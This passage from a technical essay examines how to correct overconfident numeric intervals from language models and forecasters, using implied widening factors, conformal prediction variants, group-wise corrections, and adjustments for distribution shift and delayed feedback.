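| DeepSeek v3.2, forecasts | 90% | 62% | 1.9 | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, machine-learning experiments | 80% | 51% | 1.8 | 91% |
| FermiEval average, rough estimates | 99% | 65% | 2.8 | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, population statistics | 95% | 43% | 3.5 | 82% |
| GPT-5.2, population statistics | 95% | 20% | 7.7 | 46% |
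| Claude Haiku 4.5, population statistics | 95% | 9.5% | 16 | 23% |

The implied factors are all below the human figure for the forecasts that Qin and Andriushchenko collected, and all above it for the population statistics of Hobor and colleagues, where coverage of 44% down to 9% implies factors of 3.4 to 17. The factor is closest to the human figure on FermiEval, whose rough estimates most resemble the quiz questions psychologists use. Even there it depends on the confidence level, since GPT-4o-mini's results imply factors of 1.8 at 90%, 2.4 at 95% and 2.8 at 99%.

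The human factor is for 90% ranges, but the models gave 95% intervals, so a larger factor may be fairer. If people's 95% ranges also contained the truth half the time, the human factor at that level would be 2.9. Widening the intervals by that factor would bring Opus 4.5's coverage on the population statistics to about 90%, which is respectable, but GPT-5.2's only to 54%.

Some of the forecasting factors are probably too low, because models could look up the answers to some of the questions. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had looked up a fifth of the answers, its coverage on the real forecasts would be about 74% and its factor would be 1.5, which is still far below 2.4.

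Widening intervals too much worsens their interval score. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were normal and centred, widening its 90% intervals by the human factor of 2.4 would make its average score about a third worse. The same factor would improve DeepSeek v3.2's score by about a quarter. It would make no difference at a raw coverage of about 71%, and would worsen the scores of models above that, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Heavier tails would raise this threshold, because wide intervals would then avoid more of the misses that the score penalises heavily.

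The harm from a fixed factor is clearest where intervals are already too wide, as GPT-4o-mini's 60% intervals were on MMLU exam questions. Any factor above 1 moves coverage further above the stated level, and nobody would know this without checking some past answers.

### Testing the normal assumption

All of these implied factors assume normal errors. *CausalDS* reports how much the intervals that models calculated from its data needed to be widened, so we can test that assumption. The 95% intervals had 39% coverage, for which the formula gives a factor of 1.96/0.51, or 3.8.

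Widening every interval by a factor of 3.59, the median that the misses needed, would capture only half of the misses, so coverage would be about 70%. If the errors followed a normal curve, the same widening would bring coverage to about 93%.

The formula fails because the misses are larger than its assumption of normal errors predicts. With normal errors and 39% coverage, half of the missed intervals would contain the truth if widened by a factor of 2.0. The intervals that did contain the truth fit the assumption much better. Half of them would still have contained it at 44% of their width, and a normal curve predicts 48%.

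A commenter on Gelman's post suggested that people's errors might follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails are so heavy that it has no standard deviation. This distribution matches the *CausalDS* hit rate almost exactly, at 45%, but the median factor it predicts for the misses, 2.7, is still too low.

Much of this heavy tail probably comes from pooling, as Shlyakhter's theory would suggest. The figures combine results from twelve models, some of which needed far more widening than others, and from both clean and very noisy data. They also include 371 intervals with bad centres, which needed a median factor of 7.1. Even if every interval were widened by 7.1, half of those 371 would still miss, so coverage could not exceed 92%. Reaching 95% would take a larger factor, which would make most intervals several times wider than they needed to be.

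Factors derived from a hit rate are therefore best treated as minimums, particularly when they come from a mixture of models or questions. A hit rate doesn't show how far the misses were from the true values. Calculating one requires the true values, which also give the size of each error, so there is little reason to use the formula instead of ranking the errors directly, except when a study has published only its coverage.

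### Fixed and fitted factors

A conformal correction fitted to only ten or fifteen past answers depends heavily on luck. A fixed factor doesn't have this noise, so it could easily do better if it were close to the right value.

Suppose 12 of a model's first 20 intervals at the 90% level contain the truth. The implied widening factor is 2.0, but the Wilson range for coverage runs from 39% to 78%, so the factor could be between 1.3 and 3.3. The human figure of 2.4 is well inside that range. With 60 hits out of 100, the range shrinks to between 1.6 and 2.4, and the data are then much more informative than the analogy with people.

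However, a fixed factor doesn't improve with more data. If 2.4 is wrong for a particular model, it will be just as wrong after a thousand questions, and the method has no way to detect the error. A borrowed factor also lacks the coverage guarantee of conformal prediction, because it depends on the new forecaster being as overconfident as the old ones, the question having the same form, and the errors having the same tails.

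Forecasters may also change their intervals in response to mistakes or to the correction itself. Boutros and colleagues found that finance chiefs widened their later intervals after the market return fell outside an earlier one, so a factor based on their first forecasts would be too large for the later ones. Gelman notes that someone who knows that people's ranges are too narrow may have widened theirs already. Multiplying a language model's intervals afterwards doesn't affect the answers it gives, but changing the prompt can. Naming the 90% level in the prompt raised GPT-5.4's coverage from 68% to 75%, which lowers its implied factor from 1.7 to 1.4. Any fixed factor therefore has to be reported with the exact prompt wording it was measured on.

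### A starting value when past answers are few

The two approaches can be combined, by starting from a borrowed factor and replacing it gradually as answers come in. Clemen and Lichtendahl developed a full version of this for human experts. An expert gives a 5th percentile *L*, a median *R* and a 95th percentile *U*. The model corrects the median by a multiplier β and stretches the two sides separately:

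$$R^* = \beta R, \qquad L^* = R^* - \alpha_L (R - L), \qquad U^* = R^* + \alpha_U (U - R).$$

Clemen and Lichtendahl fitted their model to seven experts' estimates of the number of objects sent into orbit in each of 26 years. One expert's 90% ranges missed the true number in 18 of the 26 years. For that expert alone, the model's median estimates were 0.41 for β, 2.07 for the lower side and 7.73 for the upper side. The expert's medians were about two and a half times too high. Widening the ranges around their original centres would not have corrected that efficiently.

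Their preferred version fits all seven experts together. It treats each expert's multipliers as random draws from a shared population, so the data on one expert also help estimate the multipliers for the others. It can also correct the estimates of a new expert with no record, for whom the median multipliers were 0.79 for β, 1.83 for the lower side and 5.07 for the upper side.

These medians are only part of the correction, because the right multipliers for a new expert are uncertain. If the new expert gives percentiles of 400, 450 and 500, using the three medians as fixed multipliers widens the range to about 264 to 609. Clemen and Lichtendahl average over all the plausible multipliers, which gives a 90% range of 38 to 1,202, more than three times as wide. A fixed factor leaves out this uncertainty, so it will usually widen an untested forecaster's intervals too little. The example is extreme,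 with only seven experts and a quantity that varied a lot from year to year, but the same reasoning applies to a new language model.

A much simpler version needs only a pocket calculator. Choose a starting factor *k*₀ and decide how many past answers it is worth, *m*. For each of *n* real answers at the 90% level, let *r* be the error divided by the interval's half-width. If the errors are normal, the average of *r*² is *k*²/2.71, where 2.71 is the square of 1.645, so a blended estimate is

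$$k^2 = \frac{m k_0^2 + 2.71 \sum r^2}{m + n}.$$

The nine scores from the conformal prediction example (0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6, 2.0, 2.8 and 4.5) give a factor of 3.4 on their own. If the starting value is 2.4 and is given the weight of nine answers, the blend is 2.9, compared with 4.5 from conformal prediction. The blend is steadier, but it loses the coverage guarantee and relies on the normal assumption that failed in *CausalDS*. It is also sensitive to a single bad answer, since the largest score here supplies more than half of the sum of squares. Working on logarithms and removing unit errors first would help.

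Someone using this method still has to choose *k*₀, and a published result for a similar model, prompt and type of question is now a better guide than research on people. For forecasts with access to news, a value between 1.5 and 2 seems sensible, since the published results imply 1.3 to 1.9 and look-ups probably make those figures too low. For obscure statistics from memory, it should be at least 3.5, and much higher for small models. The human figure of 2.4 makes sense mainly for a kind of question on which nobody has tested any language model, and even then it should count for only as much as a few answers.

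## What can still be wrong when average coverage is right?

A correction can bring average coverage to exactly 90% and still leave intervals too narrow on hard questions and too wide on easy ones. Conformal prediction guarantees only the average. Fitting a separate correction for each kind of question helps, but it requires many more past answers. No method can guarantee useful intervals with the right coverage on every question unless it makes assumptions about the data.

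### Marginal and conditional coverage

Marginal coverage is the share of all questions on which the interval contains the true value. Conditional coverage is that share within one kind of question, such as questions about salaries. If half the questions have 99% coverage and the other half 81%, marginal coverage is 90%.

Using a single correction for all questions can easily produce this split. Suppose a model's errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 on easy questions and 20 on hard ones, and half the questions are of each kind. A conformal margin fitted to all the questions together would be about 26 on each side of the estimate.

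| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Half-width needed for 90% coverage | 16 | 33 |
| Half-width with one correction | 26 | 26 |
| Coverage with one correction | 99% | 81% |

The intervals for easy questions are about 60% wider than they need to be, and those for hard questions are about 20% too narrow. Using separate margins for easy and hard questions would fix both problems, and the margins would be slightly narrower on average.

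Multiplying every stated width by the same factor would avoid the problem if the model already gave intervals twice as wide on the hard questions, but language models adjust their widths less than that. In the forecasts that Qin and Andriushchenko collected, 90% intervals contained about 86% of outcomes when the model searched once and 65% when it searched five times. If those two kinds of question were equally common and the errors were normally distributed, multiplying every width by about 1.5 would bring average coverage to 90%, but coverage would be 97% on the one-search questions and 83% on the five-search questions. A single factor can also widen intervals that were already too wide, such as those for job statistics in OpenEstimate.

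Coverage can be much lower for a small group of questions than it is on average. If a method has marginal coverage of 1 − α, its coverage for a group that makes up a share δ of the questions can be as low as 1 − α/δ. At the 90% level, that is 50% for a fifth of the questions and zero for a tenth. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients but never for those under 25. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, imagines a method with a nominal error rate of 5% that is wrong for 10% of men and no women, and remarks that women as well as men could be unhappy with the stated rate.

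### Why no method can guarantee coverage on every question

The ideal guarantee would hold for each question *x* separately:

$$P(\text{the interval contains the truth} \mid X = x) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Vovk proved that a method can guarantee the right coverage on each individual question, for every possible distribution of data, only by giving infinitely long intervals most of the time. The result applies to questions that have no chance of recurring exactly, such as predictions for patients described by continuous measurements. Barber and colleagues credit the result to Vovk and to a 2014 paper by Lei and Wasserman.

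The proof starts with a method that has 500 past answers and gives finite 90% intervals, and a type of question so specific that only one question in 100,000 belongs to it. There is a 99.5% chance that none of the 500 past questions does. The proof then compares two worlds that differ only in the answers to these rare questions, which in the second world are spread evenly over an enormous range. The past answers will almost certainly be the same in both worlds, so the method will give the same intervals. But in the second world, the intervals for the rare questions have to cover about 90% of that range. Since the range can be as large as you like, no finite length is enough.

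The argument fails if the same question keeps coming up, because a method can then use only the past answers to that exact question. It also fails if you assume that similar questions have similar errors. Questions for a language model can recur because they are text, but people who ask for an unknown number rarely have many past answers to that same question, so in practice they have to assume that similar questions have similar errors.

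Barber and colleagues also studied a weaker guarantee, which applies only to groups that make up at least a share δ of the questions. A crude way to achieve it is to raise the overall coverage level. If at most a share αδ of all intervals miss, then at most a share α of any such group's intervals can miss, even if every miss falls in that group. For 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the questions, the overall level has to be 99.5%. With normal errors this makes the intervals 43% wider, and conformal prediction then needs at least 199 past answers instead of 19. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better than this if it has to guarantee coverage for every conceivable group of that size. A method can avoid this limit by covering only a limited number of groups named in advance.

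### Separate corrections by group

The simplest way to do this, called Mondrian conformal prediction, is to sort the past questions into groups and run the conformal procedure separately in each one. Vovk proved that the coverage guarantee then holds within every group.

A finite 95% interval needs at least 19 past answers per group, so ten groups need at least 190. If you collect questions at random, the rarest group determines how many you need. If that group makes up 2% of questions, it takes about 950 questions on average to find 19 from it.

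Even with 190 answers spread evenly across ten groups, each group's coverage depends heavily on chance, because the worst miss in a group sets that group's correction. There is a 37% chance that at least one group will have true coverage below 85%. With 100 answers per group, the chance is under 1%, but that requires 1,000 answers in total.

*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of predictions for patients with Alzheimer's disease, found that separate corrections for each group lost coverage in small groups, falling to about 60% where there was only one past patient. The strict conformal rule would make the interval infinite in that case. A single pooled correction lost coverage in groups whose errors had heavier tails than the population's. Correcting groups of questions separately therefore makes sense only where the groups differ enough to justify the extra noise.

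Correcting intervals by group also requires knowing which group a question belongs to before its true value is known. QuantSightBench's breakdown by the size of the true value can therefore reveal a problem but can't be used to choose a correction. Questions could instead be grouped by the model's own median, the topic or the number of searches.

Groups may overlap, since a question can be about health and also have a very large answer. Barber and colleagues propose calculating a correction for each group that the question belongs to and using the largest. This is safe but can make intervals wider than necessary. A method by Isaac Gibbs and colleagues, which Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, describe and extend, instead adds up an amount for each group. It chooses the amounts that minimize the total of

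$$\ell(r) = (1-\alpha)\max(r,0) + \alpha\max(-r,0),$$

where *r* is a past question's conformal score minus its correction, so *r* is positive for a miss. Raising one group's amount slightly adds α to the total for every hit in the group and subtracts 1 − α for every miss. The two balance when a share α of the group's intervals miss, so every group ends up with about the right coverage even if it overlaps with others. The full method also includes the new question in the fit, trying out each possible answer to it, which is what makes the guarantee hold for small samples.

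### How recalibration can expose hidden errors

Quantile recalibration, which relabels a forecast's quantiles to match past frequencies, also applies one correction to every question. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) proves that restoring average coverage this way can greatly increase the measured error within groups of similar forecasts. The proof uses an artificial forecaster that faces two equally common regimes, A and B. The table shows one version of this example.

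| | Regime A | Regime B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Half the probability between −2 and 0, half between 0 and 1 | Half between −1 and 0, half between 1 and 2 |
| Actual outcomes | All between −2 and −1 | 2% between −0.25 and 0, the rest between 1 and 2 |
| Median before recalibration | 0 | 0 |
| Outcomes at or below it | 100% | 2% |
| Median after recalibration | −1 | −0.5 |
| Outcomes at or below it | 100% | 0% |

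Before recalibration, 51% of all outcomes fall at or below the forecast median, almost exactly the ideal 50%. To reach 50% exactly, the recalibration has to replace the median with a lower quantile, between the original 25% and 37.5% quantiles. The table uses the 25% quantile.

Average coverage is now exactly right, but the two regimes no longer have the same median. The outcome is never above the median when the median is −1, and always above it when the median is −0.5. Among forecasts with the same median, the gap between stated and actual frequency has risen from 1 percentage point to 50.

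Recalibration caused very little of this error. Coverage in the two regimes was 100% and 2% beforehand, so the forecasts were already very poor in both. Sorting the forecasts by their median didn't reveal this because both regimes had the same median. The theorem mainly shows that a good average can hide large errors that cancel out, even among forecasts that look identical. It doesn't show how often this happens.

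The paper's experiments give a better idea of typical cases. They cover 14 time-series foundation models, which are trained on large collections of number series to continue new ones. Fitting the most common form of recalibration to each dataset's earliest forecasts reduced the error in average coverage on later forecasts by 37%, but reduced the error among forecasts with similar values by only 15%. In the most successful example, recalibration raised the coverage of 90% intervals for Seattle traffic from 77% to 91%. Another model had good average coverage on air pollution, but when it predicted a peak, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. Recalibration barely changed this.

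### Electricity prices

Conformal prediction had a similar problem in the British electricity study from November 2026. After the correction, the neural network's 90% intervals had about the right average coverage in 2025, but they contained only 51% of the prices above £150 per megawatt-hour and 12% of those above £200, the same percentages as before.

| 90% intervals | All hours | Above £150 | Above £200 | Average width |
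|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 89.5% | 51% | 12% | £32.5 |
| With a fixed correction | 91.2% | 51% | 12% | £34.3 |
| With a correction updated daily | 90.0% | 55% | 19% | £34.1 |
| Network combined with two other models | 90.0% | 79% | 65% | £32.8 |

The fixed correction used a separate margin for each end of the interval, and all the extra width went to the lower end. Misses below the interval fell from 5.8% to 3.9%, while misses above it rose from 4.7% to 4.9%. The past errors that set the margins came mostly from ordinary hours, so they gave little information about price spikes. A larger upper margin would still have been the same on a quiet night as on a winter evening when the market is tight.

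These figures can mislead because, like QuantSightBench's breakdown by size, they group forecasts by what actually happened. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* discusses this problem, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Even perfect 90% intervals would have been entirely below the actual price in about 440 hours of the year. Only 52 hours had prices above £200, so perfect intervals could have missed all of them if there was no advance sign of the spikes.

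The last row of the table shows that the spikes were partly predictable. One of the added models, a quantile regression forest, builds its forecast from past hours with similar conditions, and on its own it covered 71% of the prices above £200. The combined forecast covered 65% of them with intervals about as wide as the network's. Its interval score was also better, at 44.1 compared with 51.2 for the network alone. The network's low coverage of spikes was therefore a weakness that better forecasts could fix but a uniform correction could not. These percentages are rough because they come from only 52 hours, many of them close together in January.

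*TabReliBench* (2026), a broader comparison of models that make predictions from tables of data, also found that conformal corrections could bring average coverage close to the nominal level. But none of the corrections, including those designed to vary with the input, consistently reduced undercoverage in the parts of the data where it was worst.

All of these are statistical forecasters, not language models stating ranges. The same logic applies to both because the conformal guarantee doesn't depend on where the intervals come from, but the size of the gaps may be very different.

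### What is known about language models

There seem to be no published comparisons of one pooled correction with separate ones for ranges stated by language models. Epstein and colleagues fitted a single margin to all of FermiEval's questions, which range from physics to everyday life, and reported only overall coverage after the correction. Hobor and colleagues fitted a separate correction to each dataset, and these mostly worked, which is good evidence for correcting by topic. Coverage may still have differed within a dataset, for example between common and rare diseases, and Hobor and colleagues warn that the correction may not hold for finer groups.

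The closest test is in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), which built 90% intervals around the 1-to-5 ratings that models gave to answers about images. It divided 14 types of task into easy, medium and hard groups by the width of their intervals in a pilot run. Correcting each group separately made the intervals in the easy group 16.6% narrower and raised coverage in the hard group by 1.5 percentage points.

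The gain in coverage may be small because the scores span only four points. The intervals for the hardest task were 3.5 points wide on average, so they would contain almost any possible score. Estimates of a population or a company's revenue aren't confined to such a short scale, so separate corrections could matter much more there.

Differences in coverage between groups can also be small without any group-specific adjustment. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) used a conformal method to list plausible next words or word fragments. Coverage was 91.3% where the model had given the correct one a high probability, 89.4% where the probability was medium and 88.1% where it was low. The lists averaged about two entries in the high-probability group and seven in the low-probability group, so the method was adapting to difficulty. Intervals will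 adapt in this way only if they are wider where the model's errors are larger.

Cherian and colleagues found a larger problem in written answers when they studied a conformal method that deletes doubtful claims until the remaining text has, on average, a 90% chance of containing no errors. That chance was substantially lower for subjects that were probably rare in the model's training data. If numerical ranges behave similarly, a pooled correction will be least reliable on obscure subjects, where people have the most reason to ask for a range.

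Their remedy is to lower the stated probability on hard questions instead of deleting more of the answer. When GPT-3.5-Turbo answered a question about shingles vaccines, a 90% guarantee required removing nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept nearly all of it. The same idea could work for intervals. In the example with easy and hard questions, a range of ±33 on a hard question might be too wide to use, but the forecaster could give ±16 and label it 59%. The label would also have to be fitted to past answers, and there seem to be no published tests of this on numerical ranges.

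## Do corrections survive new topics, later dates and newer models?

Corrected intervals can fall well short of their intended coverage when the topic, date or model changes. In a test of a program that predicts computing speed, 80% intervals with ordinary conformal margins contained only 66% to 73% of outcomes on unfamiliar tasks. Neither Epstein and colleagues nor Hobor and colleagues tested a correction on a different topic, period or model from the one they fitted it to, so it is hard to say how far language models share this problem. Statisticians have developed remedies, but these require either knowing how the new questions differ from the old ones or learning the answers quickly.

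### Four kinds of change

The conformal guarantee assumes that old and new questions are exchangeable. A new topic breaks this assumption if the model's errors on it are larger relative to its interval widths. A later date breaks it if the world has become less predictable, as the stock market did in 2008. A new model or a reworded prompt can change the estimates and the widths. The model may also have memorised the answers to the calibration questions, which would make its errors on them smaller than its errors on new questions.

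The loss of coverage can be large. Suppose someone fits a 90% interval to normal errors, and the standard deviation of the errors then becomes *s* times as large while the interval stays the same. Coverage becomes 2Φ(1.645/*s*) − 1, where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*.

| Spread of errors compared with before | Coverage of a 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Half | 99.9% |
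| Same | 90% |
| 1.25 times | 81% |
| 1.5 times | 73% |
| 2 times | 59% |
| 3 times | 42% |

A consistent bias also lowers coverage. If the spread stays the same but every estimate becomes one standard deviation too low, coverage falls to 74%.

For memorised answers, the loss depends on how many there are. If a model has memorised a share *m* of the calibration answers and makes almost no error on those, all the misses that the correction allows fall on the other questions. Coverage on new questions is then

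$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{1-m},$$

as long as *m* is below 1 − α. At the 90% level, memorising half the answers reduces coverage to 80%, and memorising 80% of them reduces it to 50%.

Reusing old forecasting questions to calibrate a newer model is particularly risky, because its training data may cover outcomes that were unknown when the old model was trained. Only questions that resolved after the new model's knowledge cutoff are safe to use, so a forecasting calibration set goes out of date as cutoffs move forward.

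### New topics

In *OmniPilot*, Balamurugan and Bush (2026) tested how margins carry over to unfamiliar tasks. OmniPilot predicts how fast a language model will run on given hardware, so that users of a Harvard computing cluster can choose the right processors. It is a regression model, not a language model. A "workload" in the study is one language model with a given text length and number of simultaneous requests, and the same workload usually appears in several test runs.

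The researchers fitted margins for 80% intervals in two ways. In the first, they split the runs at random, so the prediction program had often seen other runs of the same workload. In the second, they held out whole workloads. They then measured coverage on workloads they had not used to set the margins.

| How the researchers fitted the margins | Coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Random splits | 66–73% | 1 |
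| Held-out workloads | 80–84% | 1.34–1.51 |

The random splits made the program look more accurate than it was on new workloads. The intervals need the extra width to reach 80% coverage there. These estimates are rough because they come from only 56 to 98 workloads. Balamurugan and Bush also report coverage of 80% to 81% with only 4% to 12% more width, but they fitted the margins and measured coverage on the same errors, so the coverage was bound to be close to the target.

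Holding out workloads helped only within the range of the data. The researchers also tried five workloads outside that range, with a new family of models, longer texts or more simultaneous requests. None of the five intervals contained the true speed, and the predictions were off by 24% to 46%, compared with about 6% normally. At least three of the intervals would have needed to be 2.0 to 2.4 times as wide. Four of the five workloads used the same model, so the results amount to one or two independent failures. OmniPilot did flag all five workloads as outside its range, which is probably the right response when no margin can be trusted.

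For language models, the equivalent is to hold out whole topics. If the topics are drawn at random from a larger pool, one question from each makes a calibration set that is exchangeable with a question from a new topic from that pool. The sample size is then the number of topics, so a 90% interval requires at least nine topics, however many questions each contains. The four datasets that Hobor and colleagues used would be too few.

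### Weighting past answers by likeness

If you know what the new questions look like, you can give more weight to the past questions that resemble them. In the method of Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, the weight *w*(*x*) of a question of type *x* is how common that type is among the new questions, divided by how common it was among the old ones. For a new question *x*, past question *i* gets the share

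$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)}.$$

The new question gets the remaining share, and its unknown score counts as infinite. You then add up the shares, starting from the lowest score, until the total reaches 1 − α. The score at that point sets the margin. If all the weights are equal, this is ordinary conformal prediction.

Suppose 80 of 100 past questions were easy and 20 were hard, and the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 10 for easy questions and 20 for hard ones. The ordinary 90% margin is about ±20. If half of the new questions are hard, that margin covers only 82% of the new questions. Weighting the past questions to match the new mix gives each hard one a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each easy one a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. This raises the margin to about ±26 and restores 90% coverage. As Angelopoulos and Bates explain, the margin shrinks if easy questions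 become more common.

Weighting makes the calibration set effectively smaller, because a few questions count for more. A common approximation for the effective number of past answers is

$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is 64 in this example instead of 100.

The method also requires overlap between old and new questions. If only one of the 100 past questions had been hard, its weight would be 50, and a new hard question would have a third of the total weight. The method treats the new question's unknown error as infinite, so the 90% interval would be infinitely wide.

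You can estimate the weights without knowing any new answers. Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. An input's weight is *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the classifier's probability that the input is new. They tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, using 5,000 random splits. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of similar cases but only 82.2% after they changed the mix of cases. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. They created exactly the kind of change the method corrects, so this is strong evidence that it works when its assumptions hold.

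Weighting's main assumption is that outcomes for a given kind of question stay the same. *KMM-CP* (2026), a newer weighting method, shares this assumption and calls it a stable conditional distribution. The language model's errors on each kind of question must also stay the same, so weighting can't correct for a new model. It may not help with later dates either, since the same question about inflation can be much harder to answer in a crisis. Weighting seems best suited to a known change of topic, such as moving from a set with few medical questions to one with many.

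### How much coverage can be lost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a limit on the lost coverage that holds for any kind of change. Their method gives each past question a fixed weight *wᵢ* between 0 and 1, chosen without looking at the data. Coverage is then at least

$$1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde w_i\, d_i, \qquad \tilde w_i = \frac{w_i}{1+\sum_{j} w_j}.$$

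Here *dᵢ* measures how much the distribution of the whole list of errors changes when we swap past question *i* with the new one. It is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If all the questions are exchangeable, every *dᵢ* is zero and the full guarantee holds.

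The formula favours giving older questions less weight, for example by weighting each one by ρ to the power of its age in questions. If the data distribution shifts by at most ε per question, coverage falls by at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With ρ at 0.99, this limit is 2 percentage points for an ε of 0.0001 and 20 points for 0.001. If the distribution instead changed suddenly *k* questions ago, the loss is at most ρ*ᵏ*, which for the same ρ is 37 points after 100 questions and 5 points after 300.

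Forgetting old answers faster reduces these losses but leaves less data. With a long history, a ρ of 0.99 leaves the equivalent of about 199 equally weighted answers, and a ρ of 0.9 leaves only 19. At 0.9 or below, a 90% interval is always infinite, because the past answers' combined weight is less than the nine full answers a finite interval needs.

The bound can be loose. If the spread of normally distributed errors doubles and many past answers are weighted equally, it guarantees only about 49% coverage from a nominal 90% interval, while actual coverage is 59%. It also depends on distances that nobody can calculate until the new answers are known. The bound is therefore more useful for choosing weights than for predicting coverage.

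Barber and colleagues tested the method on electricity transfers between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 85.2% of outcomes, and intervals that gave recent data more weight covered 89.0%. When the researchers shuffled the dates, ordinary intervals covered 89.9%, so the change over time had caused the shortfall. They also fitted intervals to one election's votes in American counties in the Eastern time zone and applied them to the rest of the country. There, ordinary intervals covered only 74.3% of outcomes, so they missed more than twice as often as expected.

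### Adjusting after each hit or miss

Another approach is to watch how often the intervals miss and adjust them as you go. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep a working error rate α*ₜ*, which determines the level of the next interval. After each outcome, they update it by

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where α is the target error rate, errₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and γ sets the size of the steps. With a 10% target and their choice of 0.005 for γ, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.45 percentage points and a hit raises it by 0.05. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss.

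| Question | Working error rate | Level of the interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 90.00% | Miss |
| 2 | 9.55% | 90.45% | Miss |
| 3 | 9.10% | 90.90% | Hit |
| 4 | 9.15% | 90.85% | Hit |
| 5 | 9.20% | 90.80% | Not yet known |

Larger steps adjust the intervals faster but make them less stable. With a step size γ of 0.05, two misses in a row would lower the working rate from 10% to 1%, and a third would push it below zero, making the interval infinite.

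The method needs no assumption about how the data change. After *T* outcomes, the overall share of misses differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

With the values above, this is 181/*T*. Guaranteeing an error rate within five percentage points of the target takes 3,620 outcomes, though the rate usually gets close much sooner. If the spread of normally distributed errors doubles and the old calibration scores stay in use, coverage recovers on average from 59% to 80% after about 85 outcomes.

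*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that the guarantee applies only to the average over the whole stream. As with plain coverage, useless intervals could satisfy it, so it is still necessary to check interval scores.

The method worked well on daily share prices. When Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of 12 stocks, coverage averaged over two-year windows stayed close to 90%. Fixed corrections failed clearly on some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The main chart exaggerates the typical benefit because Gibbs and Candès chose its four stocks to show where the fixed method failed. More importantly for forecasting, each outcome was known the next day.

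### When outcomes arrive months later

Adaptive correction helps much less when outcomes take a long time to learn. Suppose you make one forecast a day and learn each outcome 180 days later. You make the first 180 forecasts without any feedback, so if the errors have doubled, about 74 of their intervals miss instead of 18.

After that, the correction is still slow. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) studies a version that, when an outcome arrives, adjusts the working rate used for the old forecast and applies the result to the new one. It shows that a delay of τ steps splits the forecasts into τ separate sequences, each with a working rate that is updated only once every τ steps. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) handles delays in much the same way, by running a separate copy of its algorithm for each step of delay. The six-month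 example has 180 sequences, and none is updated more than twice in the first year. With steps of 0.005, even two misses would lower a working rate only from 10% to 9.1%. To make up for a doubling in the size of the errors, the rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

Using one shared rate for all the forecasts is faster but can overshoot, because misses from the first six months keep arriving during the next six, even after newer intervals have widened. In the doubling example, these old misses would reduce the shared rate to zero after about 65 results, making the intervals infinite.

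Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, bound the long-run gap between the actual and target error rates for a method with one shared margin. Delay adds (*d* + 1)/*T* to this bound, where *d* is the longest delay and *T* is the number of forecasts. With one forecast a day and a 180-day delay, this term is 50 percentage points after a year and 5 points after ten years. If the delay is longer than the time left, no feedback arrives.

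A delay matters less if conditions change slowly, so El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the time it takes patterns in the errors to fade. In their simulations, this ratio explained performance well when errors carried over from one step to the next, but less well when volatility changed or the data switched between regimes. With language models, a company may also replace the model before its forecasts resolve, so the outcomes show how to correct the old model rather than the one in use.

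### Longer horizons and stronger models

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, give good reason to doubt that we can avoid the delay by fitting the correction to questions that resolve within days and using it on forecasts for next year. They tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, on numerical forecasts at several horizons. Each forecast consisted of five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th, which the researchers scored as a full distribution. They calculated the rank correlation between the models' scores and their general capability, measured by an index that combines many benchmarks. A positive correlation means that stronger models forecast better.

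| Forecasts | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated strategy game | +0.67 | −0.42 |
| Measles in American states, 1928–1962 | +0.64 (2 weeks) | −0.42 (16 weeks) |

The stronger models did better than the weaker ones at short horizons and worse at long ones. The game forecasts covered quantities such as a civilisation's treasury and population. For measles, the models were given the first 12 weeks of case numbers from each of 1,339 seasonal outbreaks. The 95% confidence intervals for the two long-horizon correlations only just exclude zero, but the same pattern appeared in COVID-19 cases (−0.54), American house prices (−0.67) and hyperinflation (−0.59).

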